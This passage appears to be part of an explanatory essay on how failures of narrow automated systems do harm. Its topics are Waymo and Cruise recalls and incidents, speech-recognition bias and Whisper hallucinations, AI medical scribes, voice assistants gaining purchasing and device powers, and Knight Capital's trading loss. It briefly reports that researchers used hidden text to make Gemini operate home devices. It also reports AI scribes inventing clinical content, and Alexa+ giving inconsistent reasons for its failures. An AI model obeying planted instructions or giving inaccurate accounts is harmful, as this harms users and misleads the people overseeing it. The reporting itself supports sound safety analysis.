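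The RAND result is a good argument against waiting for perfection, but a weak one against a compulsory test, which need not take years. The company also writes its own safety case and judges whether it has passed, so outsiders learn about a gap only when a car does something wrong in public. A regulator could test on a closed track whether a car stays stopped behind a school bus with flashing lights, before the car encountered one on the road.

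### School buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia did not stop properly. The cars would slow or stop for a bus, then set off too early. Waymo finished updating the software on November 17 and said the cars now handled such buses better than human drivers. Austin's school district told NHTSA that five more violations happened that month after the update.

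Waymo nevertheless filed the update as its remedy in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company itself writes. In a recall of this kind, the company sends new software to the vehicles it owns without bringing them back to a garage. This recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents and opened its own inquiry after further incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026.

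On January 23 an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph stretch. The averages do cover this kind of crash, which did not involve a bus. A careful human driver might also have hit a child who came out in the middle of a block.

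NHTSA investigated the school-bus violations again in November. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), it opened a recall query, a procedure for checking whether a remedy worked, and said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the repair complete. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo said it had received no school-bus citation since March. If Waymo's reply is accurate, a later change may have solved the problem, but the cars had kept breaking the rule for months after the company declared them fixed.

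### Floods and freeways

Two other faults appeared in the spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road on April 20, 2026. The software could slow the car but still let it drive into standing water. Waymo set tighter limits that day on where its cars could run in bad weather, and it recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent repair, according to an acknowledgement from NHTSA (2026).

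NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists thirteen cases of Waymo cars driving into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car passed a sign for a closed ramp on April 11, and five did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise planned closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones and into lanes where people were working. The software had failed to recognise the zone, had put too much priority on avoiding another hazard, or both. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge".

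Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It decided on June 8 to issue a recall, began sending out new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25, four days before the last car got the update. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one.

The repair did not fix the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites a later filing that says Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, the company sent out another update meant to keep cars away from closed lanes. A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to a passage of the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

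Accounts of this last incident give different dates. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) cites a state spokesperson who said that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on November 5. Rivers reports that the filing puts three cars in closed lanes on November 9. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, says it happened the week before, near Burlingame, which fits the later date. These are probably the same three cars. If so, and if the filing is right, they already had the November 6 update.

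At about the same time, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police officers who were slowing the traffic behind them. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, then banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, effective November 11. The order covers both carrying passengers and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that earlier restrictions and repairs after the May incident had not prevented similar incidents. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company then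 stopped using freeways in its other markets too.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the company was still working on a remedy. The other concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on November 6.

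News reports give anything from "nearly 3,000" to more than 4,400 vehicles for these events, partly because they are describing different recalls. The figures for each are:

| Fault | Recall filed | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting off too early behind school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Software, complete in November 2025 |
| Driving into floodwater | May 2026 | 3,791 | Tighter weather limits at first |
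| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Software, complete on June 29 |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No software remedy yet, freeway driving stopped |
| Police directing traffic | November 2026 | 4,488 | Software, complete on November 6 |

The June recall covered only cars with the fifth generation of Waymo's system that could use freeways without a driver. The November recalls also covered the sixth generation. The figure of 2,895 comes from NHTSA's query about the buses, which isn't a recall.

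### The same mistake in every car

In the June filing, the estimated share of recalled vehicles with the defect is 100 per cent. A recall over a bad batch of brake hoses, by contrast, may cover many cars that are sound.

The dates also suggest a shared fault. Thirteen entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 is about one every three days. If the cars had been making independent mistakes at that rate, the chance of seven or more on at least one day in the period would have been about 1 in 330,000. Part of the clustering comes from the road, since a badly marked closure would confuse some human drivers too. But human drivers differ in eyesight, caution and familiarity with the road, so some would interpret the same cones correctly. The seven Waymo cars all had the same way of interpreting the scene. This is the same kind of common-cause failure as in the invented fleet, though here there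 was no crash.

These freeway entries would not change Waymo's safety figures, because its comparison counts only crashes and leaves out freeways, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. The figures could therefore keep improving even as seven cars in one night drove at speed past people working on foot. The company's average loss is low and well measured, but the best evidence about its worst plausible day comes from near misses, which crash rates exclude.

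The harm on that worst day would still be limited, because people can stop the cars quickly. A car that hits a road crew might kill several people, and a whole line of cars might kill more. Waymo tightened its weather rules on the day of the flood and restricted freeways the day after the seven entries in May. If the November 9 date is right, California's order took effect two days after the incident that prompted it. In each case, the company or the state reduced the operating domain without waiting to understand the fault.

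Repairing the software was slower and less dependable than restricting where the cars could drive. Most of the school-bus violations happened after the first update meant to prevent them, and cars entered closed lanes eleven more times after the June update for construction zones. Suspending freeway service prevents the fault on freeways for as long as the suspension lasts, but people lose the service, including on all the miles where the cars drive better than they would. A company under pressure to grow will want to resume service as soon as it believes the repair works, and in June Waymo did so within ten days of the first construction-zone update.

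### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a minor crash. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

The first impact might have been hard for anyone to avoid, but the dragging was the car's mistake. A human driver would very probably have stayed where they were. In meetings with officials the next day, Cruise staff played a video of the crash, which sometimes froze because of a poor internet connection, and did not mention the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff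 had set out to deceive officials. The California DMV said that Cruise had not shown it the full video at first, and suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, three weeks after the crash.

Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change the software. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

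For those three weeks, other Cruise cars kept driving with the same instruction to pull over. Each car could still do only limited harm, but the officials who could have stopped them had an incomplete account. Waymo's filings, which list its failures by date, gave regulators more information. But Waymo wrote the filings itself, and outsiders can check them mainly when a passenger, a police officer or a school camera has recorded the same event.

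### Cars that need a supervisor

Most cars that partly drive themselves still need a driver. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise are level 2 systems, which steer, brake and accelerate under the driver's constant supervision. Such cars are classified as less autonomous than a Waymo and have a human who can correct them, but the human may be a poor safeguard in practice. IIHS points out that the monotony of supervising wears down people's attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

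Psychologists have known about the first problem since at least the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and respond when it occasionally made a double step. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for failures, which people do badly. The operator also gets less practice at the task, and then has to take over when it is most difficult.

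Training human supervisors doesn't necessarily keep them attentive. In March 2018 a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and intervene when needed. Federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, and they also blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent this.

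A hypothetical example shows how better software can lead to more crashes. Suppose an early version makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. Mistakes are frequent enough to keep the driver alert, and he fails to correct only 1 in 1,000, so the car crashes once every million miles. A later version makes a dangerous mistake only every 10,000 miles, so the driver relaxes and misses 1 in 20, and the car crashes once every 200,000 miles. The later version makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes per mile, but the car crashes five times as often. If the software kept improving, the crash rate would eventually fall again, but drivers would face a higher risk until then.

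NHTSA examined 956 crashes in which Tesla drivers were said to have been using Autopilot. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 of the crashes it studied closely, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for how much the system let drivers do, and that drivers expected more of it than it could deliver. Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls. After more crashes in cars that had received this remedy, NHTSA opened a query into whether it was adequate. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws while using Full Self-Driving, some by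 running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road.

The investigations show that adding a human to a system can remove less risk than it seems to, and that designers have to plan for how attentive people will actually be. They don't establish that supervised cars crash more often than driverless ones. Nobody has comparable mileage for both, and people use driver assistance largely on freeways, which Waymo's figures leave out. Tesla drivers also correct many mistakes that don't appear in the crash reports.

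Waymo's cars can instead contact a remote worker when they meet a confusing situation, so the worker responds to a request rather than watching for hours to catch a rare mistake. This fails when the car doesn't detect that it needs help, as happened in the construction zones. Part of Waymo's June remedy was to let remote staff do more once a car had entered one. The company can also keep its cars off roads they handle badly.

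Tesla largely lets its customers choose where to use Autopilot. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, federal accident investigators asked carmakers to prevent drivers from using such systems on roads the systems were not designed for. Tesla later replied that such limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable.

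## What do errors in speech recognition cost, and what changed when voice assistants could act?

Speech recognition is as narrow a task as driving, but a program that only turns sound into text can't hurt anyone by itself. The harm depends on what people or other programs do with the text. In voice assistants, for example, companies kept speech recognition as the input but connected it to more and more things, first timers and music, then shopping and door locks, and now general-purpose language models.

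### From sound to text

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at different pitches. A neural network, trained on recordings with transcripts, then works out which letters or words fit best. Many sounds are ambiguous, so most recognisers also use patterns in which words tend to follow each other. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs now in use. The simplest converts audio directly to characters without using these patterns. OpenAI's Whisper learned them from the transcripts of 680,000 hours of recordings. The newest systems feed the audio into a large language model that had already learned them from text alone. These patterns help a recogniser handle noise and mumbling, but they can also lead it to produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

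Researchers usually measure accuracy by the word error rate, which compares the program's transcript with a human one:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of words the program replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript. Suppose a doctor says these eight words: "the patient has no known allergy to penicillin". If the program writes "a known allergy" instead of "no known allergy", it has replaced one word, so the error rate is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5 per cent. If it writes "patient has no known allergies to the penicillin", it has dropped one word, replaced one and added one, so the rate is 37.5 per cent. The second transcript has three times the error rate but is harmless, while the first could lead someone to withhold the right drug.

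### Errors for Black and white speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of which speakers are misheard, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using clips matched by age, gender and length. The average error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. If a transcript with an error rate above 50 per cent counts as unusable, 23 per cent of the Black speakers' clips produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6 per cent of the white speakers' clips.

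The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so the errors probably came more from pronunciation than from vocabulary or grammar. Error rates for Black speakers in Rochester, New York, who used few features of African American Vernacular English, were close to those for white speakers. But the interviews with Black and white speakers came from separate collections made in different places, so differences in recording may also have contributed to the gap.

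Later studies have found smaller gaps on easier speech. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, tested four commercial systems in 2022, with only four speakers from each ethnic group. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine open models on short commands like those people give a smart speaker.

| Speech | System | Black speakers | White speakers |
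|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, published in 2020 | Average of five commercial systems | 35% | 19% |
| Word lists, tested in 2022 | Average of four commercial systems | 20% | 15% |
| Commands, published in 2026 | Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Commands, published in 2026 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% |

The rows don't form a trend, because commands are much easier to transcribe than interviews. In the 2026 test, Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine models, although for Whisper-large-v3 the difference from white speakers could be due to chance. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, but it still made three times as many errors for them as for white speakers, compared with almost twice as many in 2020. So recognition improved for everyone, but more for white speakers.

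Other differences between the speakers don't seem to explain the gap for Black speakers. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) ran three older models on the same collection and compared speakers who differed in only one recorded trait. Apparent gaps between men and women and between age groups disappeared, but the gap for Black speakers remained.

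Ordinary conversation is still hard to transcribe, at least for small or older systems. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports error rates between 28.5 and 56.4 per cent for five such systems on conversational African American English.

Newer systems don't reliably close the gap between accents either. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, and compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The gap shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets. In the worst case, the error rate on one Ugandan accent was 65 percentage points higher for a Meta model than for the Whisper model released before it. Meta had designed its model to cover more than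 a thousand languages but hadn't checked it on that kind of speech.

### Whisper's invented sentences

Most recognition errors are wrong or missing words, which a reader can often spot, but Whisper sometimes adds whole sentences. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short clips through it in April and May 2023. The clips came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group without it. The researchers processed every clip twice, then checked by hand those where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words.

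The researchers found invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4 per cent. The true figure may be higher, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both transcriptions of a clip. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38 per cent included something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false claim to authority. When one speaker described a boy about to take an umbrella, Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people.

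Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of clips from the others. Pauses probably explain part of the difference, since 41 per cent of the audio from people with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15 per cent for the others. OpenAI then updated Whisper, and by December 2023 it invented text in only 12 of the 187 clips where it had done so before. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing on the same clips. That comparison favours the rivals, though, because the researchers had chosen clips on which Whisper had failed.

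Recent tests show that Whisper still invents text when no one is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Whisper-large-v3 produced text for 40.3 per cent of recordings that contained no speech. On a different set of such recordings, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.88 per cent and reduced it to 27.33 per cent by adjusting the model's internal activity. The rates would be far lower in ordinary conversation, but a recorder left running in an empty room would also capture audio without speech.

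The larger version of Whisper did worse than the small one in that test, at 86.88 per cent compared with 72.63. Ginjala and colleagues found something similar with Indian accents. Whisper-large-v3 makes fewer errors overall than the medium version, but on Indian-accented speech its error rate was 19.0 per cent, compared with 13.2 for the medium version. The larger model got fewer words wrong but added far more words that nobody had said, many of them in repeating loops. Its better overall average did not show that this kind of error had become more common.

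### The same mistake in a patient's record

The same speech recogniser, with the same error rate, can do more or less harm depending on how its text is used. If it writes "fifty" when someone has said "fifteen" in a message about when to meet, the mistake causes a little confusion, and the friend can ask. In a patient's record, the same mistake turns a dose of 15 milligrams into 50, and a nurse or pharmacist who wasn't in the room may act on it months later.

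Many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the notes. *For the record*, a review of the technology, points out that transcription only has to be faithful to what people said, but writing a clinical note takes judgement about what matters and what to leave out. A scribe can therefore get every word right and still write a false note. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then decided on a wrist brace. One scribe recorded the splint as applied, a mistake that the word error rate would not count.

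*Beyond human ears* reports estimates that AI scribes invent things about 1 to 3 per cent of the time, depending on what the researchers count. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the largest manual check, by Asgari and colleagues, which covered 12,999 sentences. It found that 1.47 per cent of sentences were invented and 3.45 per cent of the material was missing. About 44 per cent of the invented sentences, or one in every 155 sentences overall, could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care. If such sentences fell at random, a 30-sentence note would have about an 18 per cent chance of containing one. The check covered 18 experimental set-ups, so a finished product might do better.

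Some errors are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a Dutch cardiology clinic's AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", which any doctor would notice before signing. But the clinic also found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had mentioned their cancer history. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, another scribe got only 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated medication histories, but these included a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergy and a combination drug for urinary symptoms recorded as a similar one. Such errors are harder to catch because they look like correct entries. As scribes improve, the absurd errors will probably disappear first, so a larger share of those that remain will be plausible.

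Mistakes also reach real patients' records. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who found a false claim in a medical letter that she had taken the drug. In England, the patients' body Healthwatch found that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device. These individual reports don't show how often patients are harmed.

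The main safeguard is the doctor, who has to read and sign the note. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that doctors in one medical group considered their scribe safe as long as somebody examined every note, but they were auditing their own notes. With a scribe, the Dutch clinic spent about 30 per cent less time on documentation, and a trial by Lukac and colleagues found some improvement in burnout, along with clinically significant inaccuracies (reported in Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*). But careful checking uses up some of the time saved, and a doctor who has read fifty accurate notes will be tempted to skim the next one.

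### Assistants that could only talk

Apple launched Siri in 2011 and Amazon launched Alexa in 2014. At first they mostly set timers, played music and answered questions. After recognising the speech, the software matched each request to a command that developers had written in advance. If it misheard "fifteen" as "fifty", the timer rang late.

An assistant that only talks can still do harm if somebody follows its advice. In December 2021 a ten-year-old American girl asked Alexa for a challenge, and it suggested a dangerous stunt with a coin and an electrical socket that it had found on a web page. Her mother was there and stopped her, and Amazon said it had fixed the error. The software had recognised the girl's words correctly, so a lower word error rate would not have helped.

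### Buying things and opening doors

Once voice assistants could place orders, the same mistakes could cost users money. In January 2017 news spread that a six-year-old in Texas had ordered a $170 doll's house through her family's Echo, Amazon's smart speaker. When a San Diego television presenter repeated the story on air, viewers complained that their Echos had tried to order doll's houses too. One broadcast had reached many copies of the same software, which couldn't distinguish a customer's voice from a television's. Amazon pointed out that customers could require a spoken code for purchases or turn voice purchasing off.

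In 2016 a man in Missouri reported that his neighbour had shouted through the closed front door, asking Siri to unlock it. An iPad in the living room picked up the request and the lock opened. Siri recognised the words correctly, even through a door, but did not properly check whether the speaker had permission to give the command. That check had hardly mattered when the most a stranger could do was change the music.

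Asking users to confirm by voice doesn't always catch errors. In 2018 an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. According to Amazon, the device mistook a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and later speech for a request to send a message. It asked aloud who should receive the message, and mistook more of the conversation for a name in the contact list. It then asked the couple to confirm the name, and mistook something else they said for "right". The confirmation step was a poor backup because it used the same recogniser, in the same room, as the steps it was meant to check, so the same conditions could cause both to fail.

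Companies responded by setting different safeguards for different actions. Assistants carry out requests for music, timers and lights immediately. For an ordinary voice purchase, Alexa names the product and price and asks whether to buy it, and the customer can choose to require a code as well. To open a lock through Alexa, the owner has to switch the feature on and then speak a PIN. Google lets device makers require a PIN or a spoken yes for locks and garage doors, and Siri asks the user to unlock an iPhone first. A PIN protects against a neighbour or a television better than a spoken yes does, although anyone in the room can overhear it.

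### Assistants rebuilt on language models

In 2025 Amazon introduced Alexa+, which uses large language models to interpret requests and choose which services to call. A customer no longer needs to know the right command, and one request can set off several steps. In Amazon's example of a broken oven, Alexa+ would find a repair service on the web, log in, arrange the visit and report back without the customer's supervision. The example comes from Amazon's description of the product rather than a test, but it shows how much autonomy the company intended.

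Amazon kept adding powers through 2026:

- In July it announced deeper control of smart-home devices and Amazon Wallet, which offers instant checkout by voice for bookings, according to Mehrotra (2026), in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*.
- In October a partnership with the travel company eDreams ODIGEO let customers book holidays through an Echo, as Wilmot (2026), in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*, reports.
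- Later that month its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, reached more than 100 kinds of task, including changing subscriptions, tracking refunds and updating delivery instructions, according to Sood (2026), in *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more*.
- In November Amazon began inviting American customers to shop by text message, as Tate (2026), in *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon*, describes. A texted order involves no speech recognition at all.

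Some purchases no longer require the customer to confirm them when they are made. In November 2025 Amazon gave Rufus, its earlier shopping assistant, an automatic purchase option. The customer sets a target price, the software buys the product if the price falls that far, and the customer has 24 hours to cancel. This works well for headphones but would work badly for a non-refundable flight. It is unclear how often the instant checkout for bookings still requires the customer to confirm.

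In October 2025, Google began replacing its older assistant on home speakers with Gemini for Home, which can control devices and describe what home cameras have recorded. Apple has moved more slowly. In March 2025 it postponed a Siri that could act inside apps, and in January 2026 it said Google's Gemini models would support a new version. Apple's design keeps part of the older approach, because each app's developer declares which actions Siri may take in it and can require confirmation for any of them. The list of actions is still finite, but the language model can combine them in ways no developer has tested.

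The documented failures of these newer assistants are mostly small. A reviewer for The Verge wrote in December 2025 that Alexa+ could not reliably run her coffee machine, which the older Alexa had done dependably, and that it gave a different reason each time it failed. Gemini for Home sent an Ars Technica reviewer a summary describing a deer in the family room, when the camera had recorded a dog. Nobody was hurt, but the same mistake would matter more if the summary could trigger an alarm or a call to the police.

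Language models have a more serious weakness. Older assistants acted on what somebody said to them, but a language model also reads messages and documents for the user and can mistake text inside them for a request. In 2025 researchers used hidden text to make Google's Gemini operate devices in a home. Google said it knew of no real attack that used the method, and it had added filters for suspicious content and more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions.

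### Which change added the risk

An invented example separates the effect of better recognition from the effect of being able to act. Suppose an early assistant misunderstands 50 of every 1,000 commands, and each mistake costs five cents' worth of annoyance. A later assistant misunderstands only 20. Its maker then lets it buy things, and one command in 20 is now a purchase. Each wrong purchase costs $30 in postage, wasted time and unreturned goods.

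| Assistant | Misunderstood commands per 1,000 | Average loss per 1,000 commands |
|---|---|---|
| Timers and music | 50 | $2.50 |
| Better recognition, same powers | 20 | $1.00 |
| Better recognition, can buy | 20 | $30.95 |
| The same, with confirmation that stops 9 in 10 wrong purchases | 20 | $3.95 |

Better recognition cuts the loss by more than half, but letting the assistant buy things then multiplies the remaining loss by about 31. A confirmation step removes most of that increase, but only if its errors are independent of the recogniser's, which they were not in Portland.

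Real figures would differ, and Amazon, Google and Apple don't publish how often their assistants buy, send or unlock the wrong thing. Still, the recorded cases support the same conclusion. In the cases of the doll's houses, the front door and the Portland recording, the assistant did harm, or could have, because it was able to spend money, unlock a door or send a recording. Better recognition would have helped only in Portland, and it made the front door problem possible. It probably added to the risk mainly by making companies willing to connect assistants to bank cards, which they would not have done with a recogniser that got every third word wrong.

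Generality has added less recorded harm so far, but it has changed where the errors come from. In the cases of the splint, the deer and the hidden text, the system had the right words or pictures but drew the wrong conclusion from them. A company can reduce misheard orders by improving its microphones and training data, and it can test a fixed list of commands. It can't list in advance everything a language model might read, or every combination of services the model might call. A household's possible loss from its assistant is still mostly limited by the household's bank balance, its connected devices and what it can cancel or return. Each new service Amazon connects raises that limit, and the householder may not know by how much.

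## When can a narrow system do harm on a large scale?

Some narrow systems control far more than a household's money and devices. They trade with a whole firm's capital, sort a country's benefit claims, or help choose what a missile hits. In each of five cases, at least one of the usual limits on harm failed or never existed. Most of the systems did a single kind of task, though the last, a military targeting system, is a mixed case.

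### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took orders Knight had already accepted, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It did not predict prices or decide what to buy, and few people would call it intelligent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, traces the program's failure on August 1, 2012, to decisions Knight had made years earlier.

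In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which from then on would have kept running after an order was complete. This did no harm for seven years because nothing switched the function on.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once activated that function. A flag is a yes-or-no marker on an order. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written rule that a second person should check the installation, and nobody did. When orders with the flag arrived on August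 1, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

Only 212 customer orders went through the faulty code. SMARS turned them into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 19,000 per order and 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million. (Weld's figure of $440 million was the firm's first estimate.) The trades also moved the market. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors paid too much and others got a bargain.

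Knight's staff couldn't halt the system in time. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares accumulating as soon as trading began. They had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so technicians looked for the fault while the system kept sending orders. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too and turned an isolated fault into a common-cause failure.

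A simple automatic limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The final position was $6.65 billion, so at an even pace the account would have passed $2 million within a second. Knight lost about 7 cents per dollar of the position, which suggests that stopping there would have kept the loss to about $140,000. The account also held other trades, so a limit this tight might have halted normal business. But a $100 million limit would still have stopped the orders in under a minute, with a loss of about $7 million.

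Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. After the much larger loss in August 2012, outside investors rescued Knight with $400 million, and it merged with a rival the next year. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the market. The SEC had adopted that rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, in which no single program had malfunctioned.

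### The flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell faster than almost anyone had seen before, then recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists their preliminary findings of May 18 and their full report of September 30.

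According to the joint report, an investment firm wanted to protect itself against a fall in the market, so it decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the futures regulator's commissioners, puts their value at over $4 billion. The firm could have had a person manage the sale, but it used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

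The rule is flawed because volume can rise without any more people wanting to buy. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding anything for long, buy some of these and sell them on to each other. If this pushes the volume up to 100,000, the program sells 9,000. It sells more even though the volume rose because traders were hurrying to get rid of its contracts, not because the market could take more of them.

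In the flash crash, the program began selling at 2:32 p.m. and had sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts by 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In all, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings had sold a net 80,000 contracts by then, and those who wanted to increase theirs had bought about 50,000. Short-term traders had to absorb the other 30,000, which they had little wish to hold. In one 14-second period, the joint report found, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Prices fell 1.7 per cent in that time.

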